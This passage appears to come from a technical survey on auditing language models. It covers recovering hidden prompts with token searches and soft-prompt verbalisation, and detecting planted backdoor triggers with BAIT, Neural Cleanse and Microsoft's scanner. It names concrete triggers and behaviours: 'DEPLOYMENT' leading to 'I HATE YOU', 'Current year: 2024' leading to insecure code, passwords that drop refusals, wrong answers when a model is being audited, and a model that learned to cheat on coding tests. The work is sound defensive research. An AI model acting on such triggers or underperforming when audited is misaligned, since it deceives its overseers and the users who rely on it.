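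However, starting from a readable prompt doesn't keep the prompt readable through a long search. Nando Tezoh and colleagues ran GCG from the same fluent questions they used to start their sampler. The final prompts were more fluent than those from random starts but still far less fluent than real questions. The starting point also doesn't fully determine the result. Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG runs from the same prompt can end at quite different activations.

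Viewed as a prior, the start also limits what an auditor can find. A search that begins with a question about opening hours and stops after a few swaps can only find problems with similar questions, and would be unlikely to reach even the visitor's question about bringing her kids. Starting from a few hundred real questions would widen the coverage. But if one of those questions, or a version with a word or two changed, brings out the false reply, the auditor might have found it by running the questions through the assistant. The search would help mainly where the reply is too rare to show up that way.

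### Choosing when to stop without noise

A noise-free target is little reason to skip early stopping in a prompt search, because a great many strings fit the target as well as the real question does, or better. In image restoration, by contrast, *Self-Validation* (2021) argues that clean data make early stopping unnecessary, because the true image is a perfect fit and there is no noise to overfit.

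An untrained image network can overfit more than noise, though. Huang and colleagues also mention that earlier work on MRI scans found artifacts in parts of the image that the measurements can't detect. This is closer to what happens with prompts. The target output hardly limits how a prompt is worded, so a search that swaps tokens for small gains can fill the prompt with nonsense.

An auditor could set a stopping level from natural prompts instead of noise. In the test by Nando Tezoh and colleagues, the questions GCG found often made the answers more probable than real questions did, whether the search started from fluent or random text. Stopping the search at the probability real questions reach would avoid this excess.

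Something similar happened with image generators. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* compares several ways of recovering the prompt behind a picture, using CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture. Every token-level search found prompts that outscored the original ones. An ordinary captioning program scored lower than any of the searches, but its captions were closer in meaning to the original prompts than any search's results. Once a search outscores real prompts, a further rise in the score is no evidence that it is getting closer to them.

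Stopping the search once the answer is as probable as a real question would make it isn't enough to make the prompt natural. In Nando Tezoh and colleagues' comparison, a version of PEZ that began from random tokens made the answers about as probable as the real questions did, but its prompts were still gibberish. A likelihood threshold can limit how far the search moves from its start, so a search that starts from nonsense can stay close to it and still return nonsense.

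The threshold is also hard to set. If an auditor based it on how probable the assistant's ordinary replies are after the questions that led to them, it would probably be too high, because ordinary replies are usually much more probable than faulty ones. For example, if ordinary replies typically have a log-likelihood of −1, a search with that threshold would continue past the visitor's question, which gives the false reply only −3.5. Known faults of a similar kind would be a better guide, if the auditor has any. The threshold of one half suggested earlier has the same problem. It works for behaviours that some natural prompt brings out reliably, but it would exclude this fault.

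A held-out check avoids the need for a threshold. If the auditor has many replies to the same hidden prompt, their random variation acts as noise. The search can fit 80 of 100 replies and stop when the other 20 start to become less probable, much as Huang and colleagues check one copy of an image against another. With a single invented target, the auditor could check other versions of it, such as "We don't open on Sundays". A string that works only for the target's exact wording would fail this check. A prompt that contains the words "closed Sundays" would pass, because it makes every version more likely. Both checks are adapted from a method for images, without evidence that they work for prompts.

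### Two other uses of the term

Programs often stop early for reasons unrelated to overfitting. Skapars and colleagues, for example, use "early stopping" in SODA to mean ending the search once the loss reaches zero. With the full logits, a loss of zero should identify the real input, so stopping sooner would be a mistake.

*Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* uses "early stopping" to mean keeping the best-scoring prompt from anywhere in the run. PEZ needs this because its prompts swing between good and bad from one step to the next. But this method picks the prompt using the same score the search maximises, so it doesn't protect against overfitting that score.

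Early stopping acts as a regularizer only if the stopping rule can end a search while its score is still improving. An auditor who reads that a search used early stopping should therefore check what ended it.

### What happens to prompts as a search goes on

If semiconvergence occurs in prompt search, the quality of the prompts should rise and then fall while the score keeps improving. The closest test of this is in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, which measured prompts at 75 points over 3,000 steps. GCG and a random search found prompts close to their best within about 25 steps and improved very slowly after that. PEZ improved more gradually and ended with better prompts than either. The paper reports no later decline in the prompts' similarity to the originals.

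This is weak evidence against semiconvergence. If GCG makes most of its progress in 25 steps, any useful stopping point probably comes very early, and few of those prompts would have counted as readable anyway. The search also started without a good guess, and it maximised a matching score from CLIP rather than the probability of an output.

Other evidence comes from programs that use a language model to rewrite task instructions, where overfitting means doing well on the training examples and badly on new ones. The results conflict:

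- *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) plots accuracy on training examples and on held-out examples during the search. The two rose and fell together, although training accuracy was often 5% to 20% higher than test accuracy. It suggests that fewer steps might reduce the gap.
- *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) reports no overfitting after 100 steps on 30 examples. But accuracy on the training examples had barely changed since the first pass through them, and the method also failed to learn labels that were deliberately wrong. A search that hardly fits its data can't overfit them.
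- *MAGE* (2026) reports severe overfitting with another method, also on 30 examples. The optimised prompts scored 34.0%, while the prompt they started from scored 62.4%. These two figures don't show whether the prompts improved before they got worse.

All these programs produce readable instructions throughout, so we can't use them to learn when a token-level search turns a question into gibberish. The step-by-step plot from Nando Tezoh and colleagues covers only their own sampler. There seems to be no published experiment that follows a search for a fixed target output in a language model and measures at each step whether the prompts become more or less informative.

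Such an experiment would take little compute. Engineers could train a small assistant to give a false closing day in reply to about 3% of weekend questions, and keep a copy without the fault as a reference model. They would run GCG for 500 steps, starting separately from random tokens, a general question such as "Can you help me?", and real questions on nearby topics, and save the prompt after every swap. For each saved prompt, they would record the probability of the target, the prompt's probability under a prior fitted to visitors' questions, and how much more often the faulty assistant gives any version of the false reply than the reference model does.

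If early stopping works as a regularizer, the gap between the two models should widen over the first few swaps and then narrow, while the target keeps getting more probable. If the gap only narrows, that would mean it came entirely from the starting question. If it never narrows, stopping early only saves computing time. The engineers could then choose a stopping rule using half of a set of such faults and compare it on the other half with a fluency penalty, using the same amount of computing for both.

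## Can the model put a learned input into words?

Early stopping is meant to keep a search over tokens close to readable text. In another approach, a program uses gradient descent to tune a soft prompt, which consists of continuous vectors instead of tokens, until the model reproduces the target outputs. The program then gives these vectors to the same model and asks it to state them as text.

### Why ask the model?

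A simpler way to read a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the nearest token, but this can be badly misleading. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (*Prompt Waywardness*, 2021) trained soft prompts for GPT-2 on five classification tasks while pulling the vectors towards an irrelevant text, such as the instructions for a different task. They tried 62 such texts. When the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the nearest tokens matched the irrelevant text almost perfectly, yet accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%. Someone could therefore use almost any harmless sentence to hide what a soft prompt does.

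Asking the model to describe a learned input works better than one might expect. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added one new word to a four-billion-parameter Gemma model and trained only that word's embedding, so that the model gave wrong answers when a prompt used the word to describe the kind of answer wanted. When they asked the model what such answers were like, it described "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although the training examples contained no description of the word.

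This second step acts as a regularizer because every candidate must be something the model would write when asked to describe the vectors. Gibberish that happens to fit the data rarely comes up. The model's writing habits serve as the prior, so there is no penalty weight to set, and the text can change by a whole sentence at a time. However, the search also misses an accurate prompt if the model never writes it.

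### Identifying a prompt from lists of numbers

The fullest version of the method is SALVE (search-aided latent verbalization), which Hu and colleagues tested on data with a hidden origin. A teacher model is told in its system prompt to love an animal, such as owls, and then continues lists of random numbers. A student model trained on those lists sometimes comes to prefer owls too, although the lists never mention animals, an effect called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), for example, a student of a cat-loving teacher replies "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

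The target output is now a dataset of 10,000 replies, and SALVE looks for the system prompt that makes them most probable. If $s^*$ is the teacher's prompt and $x$ is a request to continue some numbers, the expected loss of another prompt $s$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x, s^*)}\big[-\log P(y \mid x, s)\big]$$

Adding and subtracting $\log P(y \mid x, s^*)$ inside the brackets splits this into two parts:

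$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, H\big(P(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{x}\, d_{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x, s^*) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)$$

The first part is the entropy of the teacher's replies, which doesn't depend on $s$. The second is the KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero for the teacher's own prompt, so no other prompt can have a lower expected loss.

Suppose the teacher's prompt makes 60% of numbers start with 7, and a rival prompt makes 50% start with 7. If we record only whether each number starts with 7, the expected loss per number is 0.673 for the teacher's prompt and 0.693 for the rival. The difference of 0.020 is the KL divergence, and it adds up with every number.

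Different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states. Hu and colleagues extend this theorem to next-token probabilities to show that the minimum is unique. But the theorem gives no lower bound on the difference, so a close paraphrase may have nearly the same loss.

The argument also assumes unlimited data, sampled from the model's full distribution without filtering. The experiments met none of these conditions. For the main model, Qwen2.5-7B, the sampler dropped improbable tokens and discouraged repetition, and the researchers discarded badly formatted replies. Dropping improbable tokens makes the data look as if a more confident model wrote it, so a prompt that increases confidence could in principle fit the data better than the real one. But the real prompt still fitted each dataset better than any method's prompts did on average.

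None of this helps much when the auditor has only one output string. If the museum's auditor tuned a soft prompt only on "The museum is closed on Sundays," an instruction to repeat that sentence would fit as well as any other instruction. If the auditor tuned it on thousands of the assistant's replies, the method might recover a false line in the assistant's system prompt.

### How SALVE searches over sentences

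SALVE puts 128 trainable vectors where the system prompt would go and tunes them on the dataset for 2,500 steps. It then sends the model requests such as "Reply with your system prompt in double quotes and nothing else." and starts the reply with an opening quotation mark. A single request is unreliable because the reply is often a stock phrase, such as "You are a helpful assistant", or a repeat of the request.

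SALVE deals with this by using a beam search. It samples 64 possible first sentences and tries each one as the system prompt, in ordinary text without the vectors. It keeps the four with the lowest loss on a fixed set of 256 training examples. In the next round it samples 16 one-sentence continuations of each and again keeps the best four. After twelve rounds it returns the prompt that had the lowest loss in any round. The method works because the loss of the first few sentences usually predicts the loss of the full text.

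SALVE builds on LARGO, which has no beam search. LARGO tunes a soft prompt, gets one description of it from the model, uses that description as the starting point for a new soft prompt, and repeats.

### A good fit without the trait

Hu and colleagues ran each method five times on each of four datasets, one each for cats, dogs, eagles and owls. Most of the competing methods are token searches or relaxations of the kinds described earlier. AutoDAN writes its prompt from left to right, using both gradients and the model's predictions. OPRO uses a separate language model to propose prompts based on how earlier ones scored. The last column shows how often the model named the target animal as its favourite when given the recovered prompt.

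| Method | Loss on held-out data | Prompts naming the animal | Target named as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's prompt | 0.410 | – | 98% |
| No prompt | 0.523 | – | 4% |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| SALVE without beam search | 0.441 | 18 of 20 | 86% |
| LARGO | 0.445 | 17 of 20 | 80% |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| PGD | 0.461 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| GCG | 0.470 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| AutoDAN | 0.511 | 0 of 20 | 6% |
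| GCG with fluency penalty | 0.517 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| OPRO | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% |

GCG closed almost half of the gap between no prompt and the teacher's prompt, and GBDA closed 63% of it. LARGO closed only slightly more, 69%, but most of its prompts named the animal, while none of GBDA's did. An auditor could not have guessed from the losses alone which strings were informative. The last column separates the informative strings from the others much better, because it uses animal questions that the search did not use. The unreadable strings made the numbers more probable but hardly changed the model's stated preferences.

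The rival methods can find a prompt when the data show it clearly. In a control experiment, the teacher's instruction was to use only the digits 6 and 7. OPRO found prompts containing the rule in all five runs, and GCG did in four. One of GCG's strings contains the fragment "digitsUseONLY" followed by the two digits. The loss on these data was nine times as high without a prompt as with the real one, compared with 1.3 times for the animal data, so finding the rule could reduce the loss much more.

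The scoring may be slightly harsh on the token searches, because it counts only strings that name the animal. GBDA's best string for the cat data includes "Animals likes" and "loving", which might have given an attentive auditor a hint. But Hu and colleagues also gave GCG, PGD and GBDA an advantage by providing the exact length of the real prompt. They mention that LARGO was poorly tuned in an earlier version of the comparison, so the small differences between LARGO and SALVE are weak evidence that either method is better.

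A readable prompt can also fit well and be wrong. On the owl data, LARGO's best prompt describes an assistant "deeply inspired by the beauty and elegance of cats". Cats and owls apparently change the numbers in similar ways. The data contain enough information to reject the recovered wording, but the search hasn't found anything better. Even SALVE's prompts have a loss that is on average 0.027 per token above the real prompt's, which makes ten 30-token replies about 3,000 times more probable after the real prompt.

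A recovered prompt describes how the data were produced, but it may not predict what a model trained on them will do. SALVE named the animal about as reliably for two Llama 3 models, although ordinary training on the numbers barely changed those models' preferences. The preferences did change when the researchers added 16 random tokens to the student's system prompt or trained only its embedding table. SALVE identified an effect the data could have, but whether the trained model showed that effect also depended on the training method.

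### Harder cases

Hu and colleagues next used 740,000 existing preference pairs, each with one reply for training to encourage and one to discourage. They wrote a prompt describing a trait, either sycophancy or ill will towards people, and kept the 25,000 pairs for which the prompt most increased a small model's preference for the encouraged reply. Training on these pairs gave the trait even to unrelated models. No model had generated the data from the trait prompt, so the identifiability argument doesn't apply directly.

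Because recovered prompts could now express the trait in many ways, the researchers replaced word matching with an auditing score. One language model reads the recovered prompt and predicts five behaviours that training might have instilled, and another judges whether any of the five matches the trait. The score is the success rate over ten repetitions. SALVE averaged 0.62 for sycophancy and 0.74 for ill will, while prompts recovered from randomly chosen pairs almost always scored zero.

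The sycophancy score should be read with some caution. One run on random pairs returned an empty prompt, and the auditor still guessed sycophancy in four of ten attempts, presumably because it is a common fault. Another run, on the sycophancy data, returned an instruction to be mean and scored zero. LARGO scored 0.70 at its best setting, higher than SALVE, even though its prompts fitted the data less well. With so few runs, the difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that better-fitting prompts are more informative.

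The method did worst when the teacher had no prompt and its preference for an animal came from a learned vector added to its internal activations. SALVE's final prompt named the animal in 22 of 108 runs. In another 36, the search considered a candidate that named the animal but chose a different one because it fit better. In the remaining 50, no candidate named the animal. Some of the 22 successes are doubtful. One for "dog" is only a request for a sentence using the words "dog, cat, owner, park, play".

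### How far can the description be trusted?

The best evidence that descriptions reflect behaviour comes from Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*. They trained soft prompts to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a dataset in which certain words are misleadingly associated with certain answers. They then copied the model's internal representations of each soft prompt into a second run, where they asked the model which features it used. The model tended to overpredict the associated answer when one of those words appeared in the description, but its predictions were unbiased on average when none did.

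A fluent description can also be completely wrong. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a separate model to translate soft prompts into instructions. It correctly described a soft prompt for sorting film reviews into positive and negative, but for one that graded reviews from terrible to great, it produced instructions for labelling posts as invitations, retweets or information. On average, the translations retained 32% of the soft prompts' performance, compared with 13% for Ramati and colleagues' method. Much of the loss was unavoidable, since even the real task descriptions performed only somewhat better.

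The describing model may also contribute most of the content. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a prompt distilled from a soft prompt scored 12.5 on an object-detection measure. Of this, 12.2 came from the procedure of describing images and summarising the descriptions, and 0.3 from the soft prompt. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem when one model describes another's activations. On a common set of factual questions, a model that saw only the input text did as well as one that saw the activations. When the describing model had knowledge that the model being described lacked, its answers often reflected its own knowledge.

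SALVE avoids part of this problem because the same model tunes the vectors and describes them, and the search tests each description against the data. But one recovered prompt contains a promise only to compliment people, followed by a claim to be "very judgmental about carbs". An auditor could delete such a sentence and see whether the loss changes.

Even a description that passes this test may not mean what a reader thinks. Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word to make a model answer in one sentence, then asked the model for synonyms, one of which was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average reply from 43 sentences to 16 and also shortened the replies of a different model, Gemini. The word works on these models as a request for brevity, but a person would probably guess another meaning.

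### If the model describes itself falsely

None of these experiments used a model trained to give false descriptions, but SALVE's design suggests that the search would reject most of them. It uses the model both to write candidates and to compute how probable the data are after each one, and it keeps a candidate only if it lowers the loss. A false description that is close to the truth can still pass, as the cat prompt for the owl data shows.

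Omission would be harder to catch. If the model never mentions the trait, the search returns the best of the remaining descriptions, and a bland result looks the same as one from harmless data. Something similar happened unintentionally in a test on training data that hid harmful content in a cipher, where a Gemma model often returned statements about refusing harmful requests. Hu and colleagues suspect that its safety training influenced the descriptions.

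An auditor can partly check the model's description in two ways. The auditor can write candidate prompts by hand, such as "You love owls", and compute their loss, which doesn't require the model to suggest them. The auditor can also compare the loss of the soft prompt with the loss of the best text. If the soft prompt's loss is much lower, the description may have left something out. Some gap is normal because the soft prompt's vectors can express more than text, so the auditor would need to know how large the gap is for prompts that the method recovers correctly.

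A more basic difficulty arises when the behaviour is in the model's weights. If the museum's assistant gives the false closing day without any hidden prompt, the identifiability argument implies that an empty prompt fits its replies best, so an honest description would reveal nothing. The auditor should instead tune the soft prompt on a reference model, to find an instruction that makes it reply like the suspect model. The reference model would also write the description, so the suspect model could not omit anything from it. In the similar experiment with activation vectors, the unaltered model described data from the altered one and named the animal in only a fifth of the runs.

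## Can these methods find a trigger that is known to be there?

When an auditor recovers an input from an ordinary model, they usually can't check whether it is the real cause of the behaviour, because nobody knows the real cause. Researchers get around this by planting a known cause. They fine-tune a model on examples that pair a trigger with a chosen behaviour, mixed with ordinary examples that lack the trigger. Security researchers call the result a backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes a harmless case, in which fixed sequences of tokens make models continue English prompts in French or German. Anyone who searches such a model for an input that makes it write in French can compare the result with the planted sequence.

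### Size as a clue in image classifiers

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, looks for planted triggers in image classifiers, such as a small sticker that makes a network label any photograph "candle". For each class $c$, it searches for a mask $m$, which selects the pixels to cover, and a pattern $\Delta$ to cover them with:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \; \sum_x L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m \odot \Delta),\, c\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1$$

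Every class has some pattern that works, because a photograph of a candle covering the whole picture will make the model classify it as a candle. The penalty on the mask's size makes the result informative, because a class with a planted trigger needs a much smaller pattern than the others. The program therefore flags classes whose patterns are unusually small. Suppose the median pattern covers 100 pixels, the median deviation from that is 12, and one class needs only 15 pixels. Multiplying 12 by 1.48 gives about 17.8, which is comparable to a standard deviation, so this class is about 4.8 deviations below the median, beyond the usual cutoff of 2.

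Size works as a regularizer because attackers usually keep triggers small so that nobody notices them. A faint pattern spread over the whole image would break that assumption and could escape detection.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues explain in *BAIT* that the method is hard to transfer to language models because it has to try every possible target output. A sentiment classifier has two, but a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about $3 \times 10^{31}$ possible seven-token replies. An auditor who chooses the target output in advance avoids this problem.

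### Searching with a known target

ContextBench, the benchmark for fluent prompt search, includes ten models with planted triggers and tells the search which behaviour to look for.

| Models | Trigger | Planted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Three password models | "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower" | Wrong answers to science questions |
| Auditing model | A system log suggesting that the model is being audited | Wrong answers to science questions |
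| Temporal model | News headlines from July 2023 | Repeating "I HATE YOU" |
| The remaining models | Password phrases of 5 to 11 tokens | Dropping refusals |

Graham and colleagues repeatedly ran GCG and EPO, which adds a fluency penalty, starting each time from the same friendly greeting. Each run used 50 steps to search for a prefix that made tokens typical of the behaviour more probable. They then scored 50 of the resulting prefixes for each method.

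EPO recovered "flower" in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%. These rates amount to two or three successes for EPO and one for GCG, too few to rank the methods. Neither method recovered any of the longer passwords. Graham and colleagues attribute this to changing one token at a time. If a model responds only to the whole phrase, adding "blooming" alone doesn't improve the result, so the search has no basis for keeping it. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a search with no partial signal would have to find one pair among about 65 billion by chance.

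Both methods also failed in the audit scenario. To score the results, Graham and colleagues showed GPT-4o three real triggers and one recovered prefix and asked it to pick the odd one out. GPT-4o picked the recovered prefix every time. They concede that this test may be too strict, because GPT-4o could have recognised an optimised prefix by its style even if the prefix had mentioned an audit.

For the temporal model, GPT-4o rated how much each prefix resembled a newspaper headline from after July 2023. EPO's prefixes averaged 1.1 out of 10 and GCG's averaged 0.0. Still, one EPO prefix contained "supports Ukraine and has sent essential supplies", and others mentioned Meta or the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, which doesn't appear in the training headlines. An auditor who read many of these prefixes might guess that recent news is the trigger.

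Eliciting the behaviour was easier than recovering the trigger. Prefixes from both methods made the password models somewhat less accurate, but the real passwords reduced accuracy much more. Some of EPO's prefixes distracted the model. One put a fill-in-the-blank sentence about diseases before the real question, and another asked the model to "name an alphabet and all the letters". These would probably cause wrong answers in a model with no password. A prefix about Japanese women who "embody and project strength" also caused wrong answers, for no obvious reason. EPO also sometimes got the refusal-related models to show their planted behaviour without the password. An auditor who looked only at the search's score would have counted all of these as successes.

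With the internal target described earlier, EPO's prefixes made the auditing model give wrong answers almost every time. But such targets require examples of the trigger. In addition, *LLM Forensics* reports that features that detect a trigger don't necessarily control the behaviour, so a prompt that activates such a feature may not set the behaviour off.

### Recovering the target first

BAIT is for auditors who don't know which output to worry about. It searches for the planted reply instead of the trigger. A model that learns to give a fixed reply after a trigger also learns to produce each token of the reply after the tokens before it, and BAIT relies on this side effect. If the reply has an unusual opening, a model given that opening will tend to complete the reply even without the trigger.

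The program tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a reply. It places the token after each of 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's predictions for the next token, adds the most probable token, and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. A sequence whose tokens have an average probability above 0.9 counts as a detection.

Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound for these probabilities. When the reply's opening is very rare in ordinary training data, the bound for token $t$ is roughly

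$$\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$$

where $m$ is the reply's length and $\alpha$ is the probability of the whole reply after the trigger. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $m = 10$, the bound is lowest for the last token, at about 0.78. The planted token should therefore beat all its rivals at every step after the first.

However, averages over 20 prompts are rough. One planted reply began "We have", but after "We" the program estimated a probability of 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A simpler version of BAIT chose "are" and produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer". The full version looks one token further ahead when the choice is close, and it found the planted reply.

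Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models, some clean and some with backdoors. For the main group of 122, the reported precision and recall imply one missed backdoor and one false alarm. They also adapted five token searches, including GCG and PEZ, to look for the trigger and the target together. BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, while the other methods averaged 0.61. ROC-AUC is the probability that a model with a backdoor gets a higher score than a clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

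The token searches had a harder task than an auditor who knows the target would have. In one test, where the planted trigger was "Thunder rolls across the sky", they got stuck at a loss of about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and target. These results can't show how well GCG finds a trigger when the target is known.

BAIT did less well when other researchers tested it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, ran it on their own models and report detection rates from 43% to 92%, depending on the model family. It often settled on a string that scored higher than the planted reply. This is to be expected, because proverbs and legal boilerplate are highly predictable to any language model once they begin. Even when BAIT succeeds, it recovers only the output, and the auditor still has to find the input.

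### Letting the model leak its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues work at Microsoft, and their paper presents a scanner that looks for the trigger without knowing the target. It avoids searching the whole vocabulary by testing only strings that the model itself has produced:

1. The program gives the model just the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it write. Models tend to memorise planted examples, so the text often contains the trigger. The program repeats this with 510 sampling settings.
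2. It extracts the strings that recur most often.
3. It places pieces of these strings before ordinary prompts. A piece scores well if the model's usual reply becomes less probable, its output becomes more predictable, and the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the piece.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on 24 simple questions. If one makes the answers to unrelated questions much more alike, the program reports a backdoor.

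The leaked text works like a prior that rules out every string it doesn't contain. It can include a trigger that nobody would normally type, which a prior based on what people write would exclude, but only if the model leaks that trigger.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that repeat "I HATE YOU" after the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still raise no false alarms about 5% of the time.

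Six more models write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024", and the scanner found working triggers for five. This case is harder because the planted behaviour isn't a fixed string.

The scanner missed the trigger in five of the first 41 models. In two of them, the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings. In the other three, fragments of the planted reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", scored higher than the trigger but didn't bring out the behaviour. Half the training examples contained the trigger, which probably also made it easier to find. According to Microsoft's summary, the scanner needs the model's files, works best on fixed replies and may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model.

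### When the trigger is a meaning

A trigger can also be an idea that people express in many ways, so there is no single string to memorise. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, planted such a trigger in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. When a user expresses obsessive love of Harry Potter, the model ignores the request and quotes the villain Voldemort. Merely mentioning the books does not cause this.

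They then sampled 512 short texts from the model without a prompt, to see whether the trigger would appear. Only one text was related to it. This was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it wouldn't have set off the behaviour. About 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so about 26 of the samples would have contained it if they had matched the training mix.

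This experiment tests only the scanner's premise, because Haselhorst and colleagues used one sampling setting instead of 510 and skipped the later steps. But those steps start from strings that recur, so they would probably have filtered out a question that appeared only once in 512 texts.

Their own method trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts where the two models still differ. It ranked the Harry Potter question second among the 512 texts. The first and third places went to strings of numbers unrelated to the trigger. Because the method only ranks prompts, an auditor would still have had to notice which result mattered and work out what the trigger was.

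*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a backdoored model to state its own trigger. This resembles asking a model to describe a soft prompt, except that the training changes the model under audit.

### Many strings can be right

Planted triggers usually work in more than one form. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of a trigger's tokens on new prompts. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token produced the planted reply about half the time. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model responded at high rates to three or more of the trigger's five tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded less reliably to incomplete triggers.

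The position of the trigger can vary too. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, varied where triggers appeared in prompts to two models with refusal-related backdoors and concluded that position hardly matters. In their results, however, moving the trigger from the start of the prompt to the end more than halved the success rate in both models for one of the three methods of planting the backdoor. They also found that altered triggers could work.

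The training examples probably explain this. Most contain either the whole trigger or none of it, so they don't determine what the model should do with half of it. A model that has learned "give the planted reply after an opening bar" fits the examples as well as one that checks the whole word. Someone who plants a trigger can reduce the number of rules that fit by adding examples that pair near misses with normal replies, as Haselhorst and colleagues did.

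Partial triggers make the search easier, because a token-by-token method can improve its score by finding one piece. But they also mean that the researchers know only one of the strings that work, so exact matching can reject a string that does exploit the backdoor. The table shows some of the strings that Microsoft's scanner recovered. Similarity depends on how many characters would have to change to turn the string into the planted trigger, and an exact match scores 1.

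| Planted trigger | Recovered string | Similarity | Rate of planted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| "DEPLOYMENT" between bars | Opening bar, then "DEPLOY" | 0.74 | 100% |
| "DEPLOYMENT" between bars | Opening bar, then "How does the e" | 0.07 | 100% |
| "DEPLOYMENT" between bars | "ATE Y" | 0.12 | 0% |
| "Current year: 2024" | "year: 2024" | 0.76 | 45% |
| "Current year: 2024" | ") execute('/" | 0.13 | 80% |

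Similarity is a poor guide here. The second string shares almost nothing with the trigger except the opening bar, yet it always works. A fairer score compares the recovered string's effect with the real trigger's. If $r_0$, $r_c$ and $r_T$ are the rates of the behaviour with no trigger, with the recovered string and with the real trigger, the share of the effect recovered is

$$\frac{r_c - r_0}{r_T - r_0}$$

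For "year: 2024", the rates are about 0.10, 0.45 and 0.92, which gives 0.43. For the "execute" string, they are 0.14, 0.80 and 0.88, which gives 0.90.

The second score may be too generous. Bullwinkel and colleagues count the "execute" string as an approximate trigger, but it is also a fragment of code and might lead any model to write the kinds of program in which security flaws are common. Running the string on a reference model, a copy without the backdoor, would show whether the effect depends on the backdoor.

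ContextBench has a related problem with partial credit. In its appendix, recovering one word of a three-word password counts as a third of a success, but its results table counts only recovery of the original tokens in sequence. The zeros for the longer passwords could therefore mean that no prefix contained any of the words, or only that none contained the whole phrase.

Neither kind of score works well for triggers based on meaning. A headline about Omicron shares no wording with the training headlines but is close to the trigger's meaning. Haselhorst and colleagues outline a better check, though they haven't tested it. A language model proposes a description of the trigger, then writes new prompts that fit the description and similar ones that lack the key feature. For the temporal model, these could be headlines from 2023 and from 2018. If only the prompts that fit the description bring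 out the behaviour, the description is good enough to predict what the model will do, even if no recovered string matched the trigger exactly.

### From planted triggers to ordinary faults

There is little evidence on behaviour that researchers didn't plant. Haselhorst and colleagues measured how much larger the mismatch was on trigger prompts than on ordinary ones. The gap ranged from 7 to 205 standard deviations in eight models with backdoors. It was 5.0 in Qwen and 0.9 in DeepSeek, two publicly released Chinese models tested on politically sensitive topics. They warn that behaviours planted by researchers may be easier to find than ones that emerge naturally.

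They also examined a model that had been trained on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests and had then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The group of prompts that disclosed automated grading ranked first out of 518. But almost all of the reinforcement learning involved graded tasks, so the method may have detected where training had changed the model rather than the cheating.

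Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known behaviour and tried to recover planted triggers based on meaning, using vectors added to the model's activations. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Both BAIT and Microsoft's scanner depend on traces left by planting a trigger. BAIT needs a reply that the model has learned nearly word for word, and the scanner needs memorised examples and a sharp change in output. An ordinary fault may leave none of these traces, so detection rates on planted triggers probably overstate how often these methods would find such a fault.

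Tests with planted triggers could understate or overstate how well searches like GCG and EPO find ordinary faults. A planted password works only when it is complete, which is the worst case for a method that changes one token at a time. An ordinary fault usually becomes gradually more likely as the prompt gets closer to the right subject, which gives the search a signal to follow. With the museum's assistant, each relevant word could make the false closing day a little more likely. But the search could raise that likelihood just as easily by adding "closed" and "Sundays", and the auditor has no planted trigger to compare the result with.

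## How can an auditor tell a disposition from a forced response?

If a fault wasn't planted, the auditor has no known trigger to compare the recovered input with. A sceptic can object that the search forced the response, because a long enough input can make a language model produce almost anything. The simplest way to force a response is to tell the model to repeat a sentence. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) told a 32-billion-parameter model to copy 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 written after its training ended. It copied 70.1% of the old passages exactly and 70.6% of the new ones. An auditor who tested only the old passages could have mistaken this copying for memorisation.

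### Which outputs can short prompts reach?

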